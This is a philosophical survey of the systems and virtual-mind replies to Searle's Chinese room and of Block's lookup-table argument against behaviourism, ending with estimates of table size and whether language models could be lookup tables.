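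Once the operator internalises the system, the system is part of the operator, which supplies the missing premise. Copeland accepts that the argument is now valid. Its weakness is its reliance on the principle that if a person cannot do something, no part of that person can.

To test the principle, Copeland imagines that AI researchers have kidnapped a man and wired his brain to a screen. They imprint a program on a small area of his cortex without damaging any of his abilities. The program proves theorems in tense logic, the logic of statements about the past and future. The man sees the theorems and proofs on the screen but cannot understand them. Copeland says that a part of the man can prove these theorems even though the man himself cannot.

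Searle could insist that the man can now prove theorems even though he denies it. But if the man's denial can be dismissed, so can the operator's, and Searle's argument depends on believing the operator. Alternatively, Searle could limit the general principle to understanding. Copeland doubts that this would work, partly because Searle has written that he finds nothing odd in saying that his brain understands English, and so has already accepted that a part of a person can understand something.

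Damper dismisses the kidnapping story as wildly implausible. It is at least as plausible as the story of a man who memorises a program for the whole of Chinese conversation, and Damper would agree, since he distrusts both. Copeland has also used a more familiar example. On one account of how people catch cricket balls, parts of the brain solve tensor equations that most cricketers could not solve themselves.

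A better answer for Searle would be that neither the patch of cortex nor the cricketer's brain literally proves or solves anything. He says much the same about computers that appear to do arithmetic. This answer protects the principle, but his reason for denying that a part of the operator understands Chinese would then be that running a program is never enough for understanding, which is what he set out to prove.

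Copeland finds the same mistake in Searle's Chinese gym argument, along with another one. He imagines the people in the gym passing one another green tokens for excitatory connections and red ones for inhibitory connections. None of them learns Chinese, and Searle concludes that the gym does not understand Chinese, and then that the neural network it simulates does not either. Even people who accept the first conclusion should hesitate over the second. Searle often warns that a simulation need not have the properties of the thing it simulates, and if so, the gym's lack of understanding would not show whether the network understands Chinese.

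### A law that turns symbols into meaning

In *A Logical Hole in the Chinese Room*, Shaffer (2009) attacks Searle's argument without saying that anyone in particular understands. Shaffer breaks the story into six statements, from the operator's ignorance of Chinese to his faultless performance. Searle then needs the further premise that if all six statements can be true together, syntax is not sufficient for mental content.

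Supporters of the systems reply can answer in two ways. They can say that anyone who ran the program would know Chinese, so the six statements cannot all be true. Or they can accept the story and say that the room understands. Shaffer thinks both answers beg the question, because each assumes that running the right program is enough for understanding.

Shaffer imagines a world like ours but with a law of nature that makes meaning emerge from any sufficiently rich system of symbols, much as liquidity emerges in ordinary matter. In that world, an operator whose program was not rich enough would not understand Chinese, yet syntax could still be sufficient for meaning. To save the argument, Searle would have to show that there could be no such law, and Shaffer sees no sign that he can.

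Nute (2011), in *A Logical Hole the Chinese Room Avoids*, replies that Shaffer has misread the modal scope of a major premise, meaning how much of the premise words such as "possible" and "necessary" apply to. Scope does matter here. If "sufficient" means sufficient in every possible world, one world in which the program runs without understanding refutes the claim, even if another world has a law that makes running the program produce understanding. If it means sufficient under our actual laws of nature, Shaffer's objection is good, because nobody has shown that our laws do not include such a law.

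That version of strong AI is weaker than the one Searle attacked, because it needs a law of nature as well as the right program. Shaffer also doesn't say what a richer program would contain, given that the program in Searle's story already answers questions as well as a native speaker.

### A subject that is neither the operator nor the room

People who find it odd to say that a room understands Chinese may prefer the virtual mind reply. On this view, running the program may create a new subject, distinct from both the operator and the room. Similarly, a games console can run two characters at once, one clever and one stupid, and it would be a mistake to identify the console with either of them.

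Cole developed this reply by considering what a full Chinese conversation would include. Schank's program answered questions about restaurants, but people also ask each other how tall they are, what they had for breakfast and what they think of Mao. The operator's height, breakfast and politics would not affect the answers. Cole argues that if anyone understands the questions, it is someone whose beliefs and memories differ from the operator's.

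He then supposes that one program answers questions in both Chinese and Korean. The Chinese answers might seem to come from a person who knows no Korean, and the Korean answers from a person with a different past who knows no Chinese. Nobody can both know Korean and not know it, so if there are two such people, they cannot be identical with each other or with the single system that produces them both.

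Real hardware presents a similar case. *Are LLMs persisting interlocutors?*, an essay about whether the partner in a conversation with a language model persists over time, points out that the computation for a conversation is spread across machines in different data centres. No single machine holds all the information about the conversation, so none of them can be the partner.

These arguments show who would understand if anyone did, but not that anyone does. A novelist can invent a Chinese speaker and a Korean speaker with incompatible memories. A reader would be wrong to identify either character with the novelist, but it does not follow that there are three people.

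In *Searle's Inside Man*, a recent version of the reply, the blogger Zinbiel adds a second pair of slots to the room, so that questions in English go straight to the operator while questions in Chinese go through the program. After a long conversation in Chinese about burgers, somebody asks in each language, "Do you know what we've been discussing?" The operator writes back in English that he hadn't realised there was a discussion. The Chinese reply is "Of course I know." The English answer is produced entirely inside the operator's head. He carries out every step of the program, but he doesn't use it when he considers what he himself has understood. Zinbiel compares the operator to a critic who has watched a film one pixel at a time, and concludes that his opinion is no guide to what the room understands.

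The Chinese reply is no better as evidence. Copeland points out that the system would naturally say it understands, but the whole dispute is about whether to take its words at face value. The two slots show that the operator cannot speak for the system, but they give us no reliable testimony about whether the system understands.

Opponents of the reply mostly argue that a second mind is too hard to believe in. Roger Penrose, a mathematical physicist, imagines a gym as large as India and finds it very implausible that understanding could arise from the activity there without affecting the consciousness of anyone who took part. Harnad observes that multiple personality has known causes, such as early abuse, and that memorising many meaningless symbols isn't one of them. Harnad (2001), in *Minds, Machines and Searle 2*, calls internalisation "decisive" and says that speculation of this kind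 could save even creationism. But he concedes that Searle's argument "is not a proof", only the most plausible prediction from what we know.

His second concession, which matters more, is that the argument works only if understanding is a conscious state that the operator can truthfully report having or lacking. Somebody could answer that the operator understands Chinese unconsciously, as people sometimes dial a phone number they cannot recall. Harnad replies that unconscious knowledge makes sense only in a being that is otherwise conscious, and that a lifetime of correspondence in a language one cannot read would be more like sleepwalking than understanding. Most people may well use "understanding" to mean a conscious state. But a supporter of the virtual mind reply who means only that something in the system knows what the words refer to has no reason to accept that definition.

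### Two subsystems in one head

Searle had already considered the idea that the operator's head might contain two subsystems, one for each language. He replies that they "are not even remotely alike". The English subsystem knows what the stories are about and that people are asking it questions. The Chinese subsystem knows only that "squiggle squiggle" comes before "squoggle squoggle". He adds that the Chinese subsystem is just a part of the English one, since the operator follows rules written in English.

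Searle credits the Chinese subsystem only with what the operator knows about the symbols, but his opponents are asking whether the subsystem itself knows more. The Chinese subsystem relies on the English one, but that does not make it part of the English one, just as a chess program is not part of the operating system that runs it. The one objective difference between them is that the operator learned English among hamburgers and restaurants, while the Chinese subsystem has never had contact with either. Supporters of the robot reply can therefore agree with Searle that this subsystem does not understand Chinese without accepting that the same is true of every other.

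He also accuses the systems reply of begging the question. As far as he can see, the only reason to believe in a Chinese-speaking subsystem is that the operator has a program and can pass the Turing test. The room was meant to show that a program and good answers are not enough for understanding, so they cannot prove that someone in it understands.

Perlis makes the same accusation against Searle. If strong AI is true, there is a second subject at a higher level, and Perlis thinks Searle offers nothing against this except his opinion that nobody else is there. Both accusations are justified, because they apply to different claims. Anyone who says the room understands Chinese needs a reason that Searle doesn't already reject, but ruling out the possibility that it understands requires a reason to exclude the second subject.

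### Stomachs and thermostats

Finally, Searle objects that the systems reply would put minds in absurd places. He says that his stomach, at some level of description, processes information and runs any number of programs. If an input, an output and a program in between are enough for understanding, he sees no principled way to count the Chinese subsystem as understanding and exclude his stomach, heart and liver. The fact that the stomach takes in food would not set it apart, because the Chinese characters carry no information for the operator either, and an observer could treat the stomach's contents as information too.

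Some of Searle's opponents were willing to attribute beliefs to very simple machines. The AI pioneer John McCarthy had written that even thermostats "can be said to have beliefs". Searle thought any theory with this consequence was false, because the study of the mind begins with the fact that people have beliefs and thermostats do not.

The objection is good against anyone who thinks all information processing involves understanding, but supporters of strong AI claim only that running the right program does. To run a program for Chinese, a stomach would need states that matched the program's and changed as the program required, whatever question it received. An observer might label the stages of digesting a sandwich as the steps of a conversation about hamburgers. If someone then asked a different question, the stomach would carry on digesting the sandwich, and the observer would have to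 invent new labels. Harnad draws a similar line, although he sides with Searle. He says that a program able to pass the Turing test could be consistently interpreted as one side of an exchange of letters, while a stone or a thermostat could not.

Choi (2026), in *A Quantitative Definition of Intelligence*, tries to measure this difference. The measure is the logarithm of the number of independent outputs a system can produce, divided by the length of the system's full description. Outputs are independent if knowing one does not help to predict another. Water runs down a 31-degree slope almost exactly as it does a 30-degree one, so a river's many responses count as roughly one. Since the logarithm of one is zero, the river scores close to zero. Choi does not discuss stomachs, but much of what they do is similarly repetitive.

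These replies explain why a stomach doesn't run a program for Chinese, but not why running such a program would amount to understanding. Searle can fairly press his opponents on this. If the right program is enough for understanding and a thermostat's is not, they should be able to say what makes a program the right one.

### What would show that the system understands

Harnad and Perlis spent much of their debate disagreeing about what each had to prove. Harnad said there was no reason to believe that computation produces minds. Perlis answered that he had never claimed to prove that it does, only that Searle had failed to prove that it doesn't. Copeland's example of Bill the cleaner also leaves the question open. To learn whether the company has sold pyjamas to Korea, someone has to check its sales records rather than ask Bill more questions.

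It is less obvious where to look for understanding. Choi complains that the standard replies are about who or what in the room understands but never define understanding, so Searle is free to answer that whatever they identify is not real understanding. Choi proposes that a system knows a subject if a fixed, finite mechanism gives correct answers over an unlimited range of questions. For example, people outside the room could ask in Chinese for the product of any two numbers. No finite rule book could list all the products, so the rule book would have to contain a method for calculating them. Choi places the knowledge in the rule book together with whatever carries out its rules, and says that this is not the systems reply because it makes no claim about the room as a whole.

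An investigator could check for such a method without asking the operator anything, which is a clear improvement on arguing about who understands. But a rule for long multiplication would pass the test, and so would a pupil who follows it without knowing why it works. Choi defines intelligence and knowing but leaves understanding to a companion paper, so the complaint about missing definitions applies to this proposal too.

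The evidence that supporters of the systems reply need depends on what they mean by "understand". If they mean knowing what words refer to, they would have to find states inside the system that, for example, stand for hamburgers, play the same part in many different conversations, and are suitably connected to hamburgers. To avoid reading too much into the output, Harnad suggests translating all the system's symbols into a code that nobody can read, and restoring their meanings only as far as the system's dealings with actual objects justify.

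If they mean the conscious experience of meaning, they would need a well-supported theory of which processes produce experience. Christian Kaernbach reported in 2005 that he had tested the virtual mind theory empirically, with negative results. Any such test has to assume how a second mind would show itself, and it is hard to know what to assume without a theory of which processes produce experience.

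Evidence about people would help too. Harnad sees no independent reason to think that brains produce minds by running programs. If researchers discovered that human understanding depends only on how the brain's states cause one another, there would be strong reason to think that a system with organisational equivalence to a Chinese speaker's brain understands Chinese. That reason would not apply to a room that matched only the speaker's answers. The operator could help find out which kind of room he was in, since he handles every state of the program, but he would have to study the rules and their effects instead of reporting what the symbols mean to him.

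## A table of stored answers that converses as well as a person

Anyone who thinks the room understands Chinese can point to the work done inside it with rules, scratch paper and intermediate results. A machine that only looked up its replies would do hardly any work. In 1956 Claude Shannon and John McCarthy objected that a very simple machine with a big enough table of responses could pass Turing's test. They thought a definition of thinking had to take account of "the manner in which the machine arrives at its responses", as McDermott (2013) notes in *On The Claim That A Table-Lookup Program Could Pass The Turing Test*. Twenty-five years later, Block built a full argument on the idea in *Psychologism and Behaviorism*. Philosophers often call his lookup machine Blockhead.

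### A definition that survives the usual objections

Block argued against behaviourism about intelligence. By "intelligence" he meant having thought or reason at all, not being cleverer than somebody else. He began by making the behaviourist's case as strong as he could.

Under the crudest definition, a thing is intelligent if it passes the Turing test. A machine that passed by luck would count as intelligent, and one that failed because of a loose wire would not. Defining intelligence as a disposition to pass is better, but it still relies on human judges, who might reject an intelligent machine because its style seemed mechanical, or accept a mindless one. ELIZA mostly picked out key words and responded to them, for example by asking a stock question about fathers when the user mentioned their own. Yet the secretary of its inventor, Joseph Weizenbaum, asked him to leave the room so that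 the conversation could be private.

Block therefore removes the judge. He grants, for the sake of argument, that behaviourists can say what makes a reply "sensible" without relying on the idea of intelligence. Conversational intelligence is then the capacity to give a sensible sequence of replies to any sequence of remarks, "whatever they may be". This definition doesn't depend on anyone thinking up good questions, because the system must be able to answer everything the interrogator could have typed.

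Philosophers already had several objections to behaviourism. Roderick Chisholm and Peter Geach had pointed out that mental states produce behaviour only in combination, as with the belief about rain and the umbrella. Hilary Putnam had imagined people who feel pain but hide it perfectly, and others who feel none but pretend perfectly that they do. Paralysed people can be in pain but unable to do anything about it.

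These are good objections to behaviourist accounts of desire and pain, but Block thinks they don't apply to his definition. A paralysed person still has the capacity for sensible replies, and so does a clever person who chooses to play the fool, which is why Block writes of a capacity rather than a disposition. People can groan convincingly without being in pain, but it seems that anyone who could fake intelligence perfectly, in reply to any remark, would have to be intelligent, though the table machine is supposed to be an exception.

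### How the machine finds its replies

English has a finite number of words and people type at a limited speed, so the number of possible hour-long conversations is finite, although enormous. Block imagines a large, clever and well-funded team that lists every such conversation in which one party's contributions are sensible, and records the list on tape. To make the replies sound like a particular person, the programmers might choose those that Block's Aunt Bertha would give at a teletype.

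When the interrogator types a sentence, the machine finds all the recorded conversations that begin with it, picks one at random and prints its second sentence. When the interrogator types another, the machine finds the conversations that begin with the three sentences so far, picks one and prints its fourth, and so on until the hour is up.

Block also describes a version that stores the conversations as a branching tree, with only one reply to each remark. Suppose the interrogator makes just three remarks and has a choice of two each time. These are some of the entries:

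| The interrogator's remarks so far | Stored reply |
|---|---|
| It's sunny today. | The forecast was for rain. |
| It looks like rain. | My garden can use it. |
| It's sunny today. / I lied. | Then I'd better bring the washing in. |
| It looks like rain. / I lied. | Then I'd better water the roses. |
| It's sunny today. / I lied. / What should I wear? | A raincoat. |
| It looks like rain. / I lied. / What should I wear? | A sun hat. |

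The last two rows end with the same two remarks but have opposite replies. The machine has only followed a different branch, but an interrogator would naturally think it had remembered the opening remark, allowed for the lie and worked out what the weather was really like. The programmers drew that inference when they wrote the entry.

If the interrogator can choose between two remarks at each of three turns, the complete tree needs 2 + 4 + 8 = 14 replies, or 28 sentences including the interrogator's remarks. Storing each conversation as a separate string takes 48 sentences, six for each of eight conversations, because each string repeats the opening it shares with others. The tree saves space but doesn't make the machine more intelligent. As McDermott observes, the machine doesn't even need to keep track of its own replies, because the interrogator's remarks determine them.

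McDermott adds that the machine must also get the timing of its replies right. A person takes longer to divide 40,803 by 203 than to add 347 and 702, so a machine that answered both questions equally fast would be recognizable as a machine. Each stored reply therefore needs a list of the times at which to print its characters. A long pause before the answer to the division would look like thought, but it would be stored in advance with the answer.

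The machine can pass only tests with a fixed maximum length. Block doesn't regard this as cheating, since people couldn't pass a Turing test that lasted five hundred years either. A critic might reply that people could in principle go on indefinitely if boredom, finite memory and death didn't stop them. Block accepts that people probably have this idealised unlimited capacity and that the machine lacks it. But to describe the idealisation, the critic has to distinguish the mechanism that understands language from memory, motivation and so on, and a behaviourist cannot appeal to such mechanisms.

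The method also extends beyond typing. Block imagines intelligent Martians whose eyes work like film cameras and send their brains pictures made of black and white dots. Only finitely many such pictures are possible, so only finitely many sequences of them can occur in a given time. Programmers could in principle list a response to every sequence, do the same for the other senses, and use the list to control a robot that behaved like a person in every situation.

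### What the machine refutes

The table machine satisfies the behaviourist definition, yet in Block's view it "has the intelligence of a toaster". He concludes that being able to reply sensibly is not enough for intelligence. His own view, which he calls psychologism, is that whether behaviour is intelligent depends on the internal processing that produces it. On this view, two systems could behave identically, and would do so in any other circumstances, even though only one of them thinks.

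A machine that gives sensible replies need not give the same replies as any actual person. Block therefore supposes that the programmers have a theory of Aunt Bertha good enough to predict exactly what she would say. The machine would then be input-output equivalent to her, at least for an hour of typing. It doesn't matter that the machine would be too large to build, because one possible exception is enough to refute a definition.

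Psychologism rules out one way of producing replies without requiring any particular alternative. Block imagines that we trade with the Martians, enjoy their films and write for their journals before psychologists discover that their minds work very differently from ours. For example, one species might reason directly in the sentences of its own language, while the other first translates them into a logical notation. He thinks it would be crude chauvinism to conclude that the Martians were not intelligent. He requires only a minimal "richness" of processing, which may have something to do with applying general principles of learning and problem solving. He wishes he could say more about this richness, but he argues that we can reject a definition without having a better one, as we could if a definition of life implied that paper clips were alive.

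That is a fair defence of the refutation. But it means psychologism is little help with systems that are richer than a table but unlike a person, since Block gives no way to tell how much richness is enough.

The argument also depends on our agreeing that the machine is no more intelligent than a toaster, and Block knows that such intuitions can easily change. The philosopher William Lycan suggested to him that someone shrunk to the size of a molecule and placed inside a human brain would find it absurd that the movement of the molecules around them could amount to experience. Block answers that we can identify why we judge the table machine as we do, which is that what it does is extremely simple at whatever scale we look at it.

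He is less patient with people who ask what he would say if human beings turned out to work like this. He compares the question to asking an atheist, "What if you turned out to be God?" An atheist who turned out to be God would have to admit that God exists, but that is no reason to believe it now. The evidence from cognitive psychology was crude in 1981, but it was already overwhelmingly against the idea that people search through stored conversations.

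### People who recite

A person could do the same job as the table machine. In Block's examples, someone who understands only English memorises replies in Chinese, and a man with a photographic memory holds a brilliant philosophical conversation using replies supplied by a team of brilliant philosophers. Block has in mind someone like the mnemonist studied by the psychologist Alexander Luria.

The person reciting Chinese resembles Searle's operator who has internalised the rules, and both would tell us in English that they understood none of the Chinese. But Searle's operator works out each reply, so if somebody gives him a new story about a burnt hamburger, he can apply the rules he has used on other stories. The reciter has no such rules and can reply only if he has already memorised that story and a reply to it.

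These people are weaker examples than the table machine in one respect, because they have desires and beliefs, which the machine lacks. A mnemonist who learns philosophy by rote to seem clever has a desire and a belief about how to satisfy it. Block grants that this makes him intelligent in the basic sense of having thought or reason, so his audience is wrong only about how good he is at philosophy.

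### Why the systems reply can leave the table out

Searle concludes from his thought experiment that no program is enough for understanding. Block thinks some systems that manipulate symbols are intelligent, including some in which a person does the manipulating. So Block can accept the systems reply about the Chinese room and still deny that his own lookup-table machine understands anything.

The operator's ignorance doesn't distinguish the two cases. If Searle replaced the program with a table, the operator would still match characters by shape and know no more Chinese than before, so the difference has to lie in the rest of the system.

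In an example that McDermott uses for another purpose, an interrogator says that his name is Pradeep and that he will ask about it later. A program can store the name once and use it in later replies. If somebody changed the stored name to Michio, every later reply that depended on it would change too. The tree of stored answers has no single record of the name. It has separate branches for interrogators who say they are called Pradeep and those who say Michio, and the programmers have already written the right name into the replies on each branch. Changing one of those replies leaves all the others as they were.

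The room therefore has states that hold information from earlier in the conversation, combine with one another and affect many different replies. A supporter of the systems reply can say that understanding consists in this activity, and that the operator is too close to it to notice. In the table machine, only its place in the tree changes during a conversation. Considering the whole machine rather than just its searching mechanism adds an enormous number of stored sentences but hardly any more activity. This distinction is available only to people who think the room understands because of its organisation. Anyone who thinks it understands just because its answers are good has to accept that the table understands too.

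Block's doubts about machine thought extend to some systems that do compute their answers. He imagines a robot double of you, with a computer in its head that uses a complete description of your psychology to deduce what you would say. He then replaces the computer with a tiny person who reads only Chinese and has the same description in a Chinese manual. When someone asks the robot in English who its favourite philosopher is, the person receives a description of the sound, works out that you would produce the noise "Heraclitus", and makes the robot produce it. Block doubts that the robot thinks in either version.

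Block's reason differs from Searle's. He objects that the double lacks organisational equivalence to us, meaning that the causal relations among its states do not mirror those among our mental states. But the Martians may lack it too, and he insists that they are intelligent. He needs to explain how closely a system's states must mirror ours, and he admits that this part of his case is incomplete.

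### Echoes and accidents

Block says that all the intelligence the table machine shows is that of its programmers. People have said the same about every designed machine, so he has to explain why this one is different. If engineers ever build an intelligent machine, he expects them to give it general ways of learning and solving problems. The intelligence it then shows will be its own, just as ours is our own even though our parents produced us. But if the table machine makes a clever pun, one of the programmers already thought of that pun as a reply to that exact conversation.

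Block compares the machine to a man called Jones who plays chess against two grandmasters, with black on one board and white on the other. Jones waits for the first grandmaster to move and makes the same move against the second. Then he copies the second grandmaster's reply on the first board. He appears to hold his own against both grandmasters, but they are actually playing each other. Georges Rey told Block that this really happened. The story is a good answer to the charge that Block invented a new meaning for "intelligent", because people who find out what Jones is doing stop calling him a genius without changing what they mean by the word.

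It could also mislead by suggesting that the machine's fault is copying. Block says in a footnote that a table machine produced by a cosmic accident would be just as unintelligent as a programmed one. It would have no programmers to echo, but its processing would be just as elementary. If he is right, finding out who wrote the table cannot settle whether the machine thinks.

### Whether the fault is in the behaviour

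Ben-Yami (2005), in *Behaviorism and Psychologism*, agrees that the machine has no intelligence, but argues that this is because of a fault in its linguistic behaviour, not because of its internal processes. He concludes that the example supports a version of behaviourism. He cites Wittgenstein's view that, as far as psychology is concerned, there may be chaos inside.

An observer could notice some faults in the typing machine. Its answers contain nothing about events after the programmers finished, and if someone restarts it and repeats the same remarks, the tree version gives exactly the same replies. Judges who compared their conversations would notice the repetition. Block answers that the programmers could imitate a Robinson Crusoe who has missed the last twenty-five years, and that ignorance of the news is not a lack of intelligence. McDermott points out that any physical system would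 repeat itself in the same way if we could return it exactly to its original state.

The robot is a harder case for a behaviourist, because Block stipulates that it acts as a person would in every possible situation. A behaviourist could reply that no table could cover everything a person does, or could count more than movements and sounds as behaviour, such as how someone came to be able to produce them. The second view might be reasonable, but it would no longer be the behaviourism that Block set out to refute.

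### The table as an optimised mind

McDermott makes a bolder objection: the table machine might be intelligent after all. He first requires that the table be exhaustive. Block had suggested saving space by combining a smaller set of trees with tricks like ELIZA's, but McDermott objects that a machine that stores the interrogator's name and inserts it where necessary is already using ordinary programming techniques. Nobody knows how to make the table much smaller without solving the hard problems of AI, and if those were solved, it would no longer be obvious that the machine was stupid.

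McDermott also forbids Block's team of programmers. In 1971 the philosopher Richard Purtill had pointed out that if a programmer wrote the computer's answers in such a test, the judge would be comparing two sets of human answers. McDermott develops this point in stages. If an actor secretly typed Aunt Bertha's replies during the test, everyone would call it cheating. Now suppose a crowd of actors prepare replies to every possible next remark, and the machine plays back the one that fits. The judge is still talking to actors, with a slight delay. If the actors work two remarks ahead, then three, and so on, they will eventually have recorded the whole hour in advance. McDermott sees no point at which the delay becomes long enough for the machine to be doing more than transmitting the actors' replies.

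His last rule is that we must allow that a computer program might model everything about a person's mind, except perhaps conscious experience. If no such program is possible, he says, then no program could think, and the table adds nothing to the argument.

Such a program offers another way to make the table. It would work in a loop, reading a remark, reacting to it in the light of its stored beliefs, updating the beliefs and waiting for the next remark. Programmers often speed up software by doing some of its work in advance, and McDermott takes this to an absurd extreme:

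1. Write a separate branch of the program for every remark the interrogator might type first.
2. In each branch, both the remark and Aunt Bertha's beliefs are now known, so replace the instructions for reacting with the reply they would produce.
3. Do the same for every possible second remark, then every third, until the hour runs out.

The branches now include every effect that the beliefs could have on the conversation, so the beliefs can be removed. What remains is Block's table, a list of instructions to print a certain reply after a certain series of remarks. McDermott asks at what step the program stopped being intelligent, given that its abilities never changed. In *RE: Implementation*, the programmer and mailing-list contributor Hal Finney (1999) had raised a similar puzzle, which he took from the roboticist Hans Moravec. Some simulations save time by looking up the next state of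 a small region instead of calculating it. The puzzle is when consciousness disappears if the original simulation was conscious and the regions grow until one table covers everything.

The two multiplying devices suggest an answer. We could turn the program device into the table device by running long multiplication 8,100 times, storing the products and deleting the rules. Halfway through, the device would look up 47 × 36 but still calculate 83 × 36. It would stop carrying digits for each pair of numbers when we stored that pair's product. Likewise, the model of Aunt Bertha would stop working out its reply to a remark when McDermott's procedure replaced the working with a stored reply. Both transformations preserve input-output equivalence but destroy the internal organisation, which, according to psychologism, can matter.

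McDermott's own rule against actors creates a further problem for him. To find out what the model would reply, the procedure has to carry out the model's reactions in every possible conversation. If the model has mental states, it seems to have them while someone is building the table, and the finished table is a recording of them. McDermott correctly calls the transformations "perfectly mindless", but a tape recorder is mindless too. If a recording of actors is only a transmission line, it is hard to see why a recording of a mental model should be anything more.

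McDermott makes two stronger points. The first is that many people dismiss the machine because they picture somebody looking things up. The philosophers David Braddon-Mitchell and Frank Jackson, for example, compare it to a person who can find square roots only in a table and so doesn't fully understand what a square root is. McDermott calls this "misplaced anthropomorphism", since nobody claims that the search mechanism is what thinks. He is right, and supporters of the systems reply say the same about Searle's operator.

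He also warns against reading too much into a tree diagram. Almost any complex program that runs for an hour and never returns to the same state has a tree of possible histories, even one full of beliefs and inferences. The diagram shows which states can follow which, but not how the machine gets from one to the next. To reach Block's conclusion, we have to know that it does so by retrieving a stored reply.

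### Where the table came from

A popular response is that we would not really be talking to the table. Finney (1997), in *PHIL/AI*, points out that the telephone on his desk also produces intelligent conversation in English, and nobody thinks it threatens the Turing test. He suggests that the table is a telephone to the past. The mind is in the person or program that produced the table, who has already reacted to everything we are about to say.

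Block had made a similar comparison with a two-way radio, but he thought the table differed in an important way. Someone at the other end of a radio hears the question and then thinks of an answer, whereas the table's programmers never hear from the interrogator and may be dead by the time of the conversation. Using the table seems more like reading a book they wrote than talking to them. Either way, Finney's suggestion implies that the table itself has no mind, which is all Block needs.

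According to an earlier post by Finney in the same 1999 exchange, Moravec thought the table would be as conscious as the program that produced it, rather than a telephone. He reasoned that each could in principle be reconstructed from the other, since the table contains so much information that one ought to be able to deduce every detail of the program from it. Finney was not convinced, because people sometimes keep a secret all their lives, and a sufficiently secretive program might have thoughts that no conversation would ever reveal.

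He could have put it more strongly. A device that multiplied 47 by 36 by adding up thirty-six 47s would produce the same table as one that used long multiplication. We could never tell from the table which method had produced it, because it contains only the answers, and those are the same for both. Recorded delays might help, but only if the methods took different amounts of time.

In *Simulation, Consciousness, Existence*, Moravec (1998) gives a more radical reason for treating them alike. He thinks that any robot or human being is mathematically just a compact way of writing a script with a response to every possible history of inputs. He thinks the mind consists of abstract relationships, and a brain, a robot or a book with enough alternative scenes is only a way of "peeking" at them. He accepts that, under the right interpretation, the jostling of atoms in a rock is also the operation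 of a self-aware mind. Most people will see that as a reason to reject the premise. If every object has a mind under some interpretation, we learn nothing about the table by saying that it has one.

In *GAZP vs. GLUT* (2008), Eliezer Yudkowsky asks how such an improbable table could have come to exist. Yudkowsky argues that if somebody calculated it from a description of a human brain, its talk about consciousness comes from a conscious source. If somebody picked it out of a vast number of randomly generated tables because it sounded human, the source is whoever knew what to look for. If a philosopher stipulates that the right table turned up by pure luck, Yudkowsky replies that the philosopher, who is conscious, selected the table by stipulating it.

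When pressed on what he would say if the table really did arise by luck, he answers that it would not be conscious, because there must be more to consciousness than inputs and outputs. He and Block therefore agree about the accidental table. The table's origin still matters as a point about evidence. Luck on that scale is so unlikely that anyone who met a working table machine could be almost certain that a mind had been involved somewhere, even if the machine itself had none.

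## How large a table of stored answers would have to be

A table machine would need far more storage than the observable universe has to hold an hour of conversation, so nobody is likely to meet a working one. Block knew this and thought it did his argument no harm. He was right as far as definitions go, but the table's size greatly affects what a good conversation is evidence of.

### Counting the conversations

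Block starts from George Miller's estimate that English has about 10³⁰ grammatical sentences of twenty words. Block supposes, "utterly arbitrarily", that 10¹⁵ of them make sense, and that an hour's test takes about 100 sentences. Each sentence multiplies the number of possible conversations by 10¹⁵, a kind of growth known as combinatorial explosion, so the total is (10¹⁵)¹⁰⁰, or 10¹⁵⁰⁰. This is an upper limit, since the machine stores only conversations in which its own side is sensible.

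The tree version stores one reply to each remark, so only the interrogator's 50 turns branch. It needs 10¹⁵ replies for the first turn, 10³⁰ for the second and so on up to 10⁷⁵⁰ for the last. The last number is so much larger than the others that the total is practically 10⁷⁵⁰.

Aaronson (2011), in *Why Philosophers Should Care About Computational Complexity*, cites a cosmological limit of roughly 10¹²² bits on any process we could observe. Specifying one of 10¹⁵ possible sentences takes about 50 bits, because 2⁵⁰ is about 10¹⁵. A table covering eight turns of conversation would hold 10¹²⁰ replies, which would take up 5 × 10¹²¹ bits and just fit within the limit. A ninth turn would need 10¹⁵ times as much storage. At Block's pace of 100 sentences an hour, the machine would run out of replies in under ten minutes.

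Other estimates of the limit change the result little. Shieber (2007), in *The Turing Test as Interactive Proof*, gives a deliberately generous estimate of 10²⁰⁰ bits, which assumes one bit in every region of the smallest size physics recognises. He also mentions Seth Lloyd's figure of 10⁹⁰, based on the number of distinct quantum states in the universe. The last column below uses all of Miller's grammatical sentences instead of Block's smaller number.

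| Storage available | Turns that fit, with 10¹⁵ possible remarks | Turns that fit, with 10³⁰ possible remarks |
|---|---|---|
| 10²⁰⁰ bits | 13 | 6 |
| 10¹²² bits | 8 | 4 |
| 10⁹⁰ bits | 5 | 2 |

Block suggests saving space by holding the test in Basic English, which has only 850 words. But a table covering all 50 turns would fit into 10¹²² bits only if the interrogator chose from at most about 250 remarks each turn, so even one-word remarks would be too many.

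### Whether a language model could be a table

People sometimes describe large language models as lookup tables too. A model reads text as tokens, which are words or pieces of words, and predicts the next one. A complete table would need an entry for every possible context. With a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens, contexts of 1,000 tokens would require 50,000¹⁰⁰⁰ entries, or about 10⁴⁶⁹⁹.

Morris, Sitawarin and colleagues (2025), in *How much do language models memorize?*, give the example of a model with 8 billion parameters, the numbers adjusted during training. The model takes up about 32 gigabytes, or 260 billion bits. A file that size could list the next token for every two-token context, which would take about 39 billion bits, but not for every three-token context.

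Only part of that space can hold memorised data. Morris and colleagues trained models on random strings, which contain no patterns to learn, so a model could predict them only by memorising them. The models stored about 3.6 bits per parameter. The largest models in the study had 1.5 billion parameters, but if the same rate holds for a model with 8 billion, it could memorise about 29 billion bits, which is too few even for the two-token table.

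Most of those contexts are gibberish, and a model might need to store only the text it was trained on. The 8-billion-parameter model was trained on 15 trillion tokens, so it has about one bit of memory for every 500 tokens. It can't have kept a full copy, but it could easily have kept some passages word for word. When Morris and colleagues trained models on real text, the models memorised until they ran out of capacity and then began to learn reusable patterns instead.

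The size calculation therefore rules out a complete table but not a stored answer to a particular question. *Representation in large language models* (2025) notes that a multiplication table ending at 12 × 12 cannot supply 13 × 12. The paper treats success on unfamiliar inputs as strong evidence against the lookup view, but not as proof that a model works by representing things.

### Why Block needs only a possible machine

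Block replies to such calculations that one logically possible exception, even one that physics forbids, refutes a definition. A behaviourist could instead claim that the link between sensible replies and intelligence is a law of psychology, not a definition. Block answers that how much information fits into a given space depends on physics. He imagines a world where matter is infinitely divisible and creatures the size of electrons record the tapes in a space no bigger than a human head. People with exactly our psychology could live in that world alongside an unintelligent table machine, so the supposed psychological law would be false there.

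Block also thinks our own universe might contain infinitely divisible matter. Shieber objects that, according to modern physics, a region's surface area limits how much information it can hold, however finely matter divides. If so, nobody could build the machine in our universe, but Block's argument about definitions doesn't depend on anyone building it.

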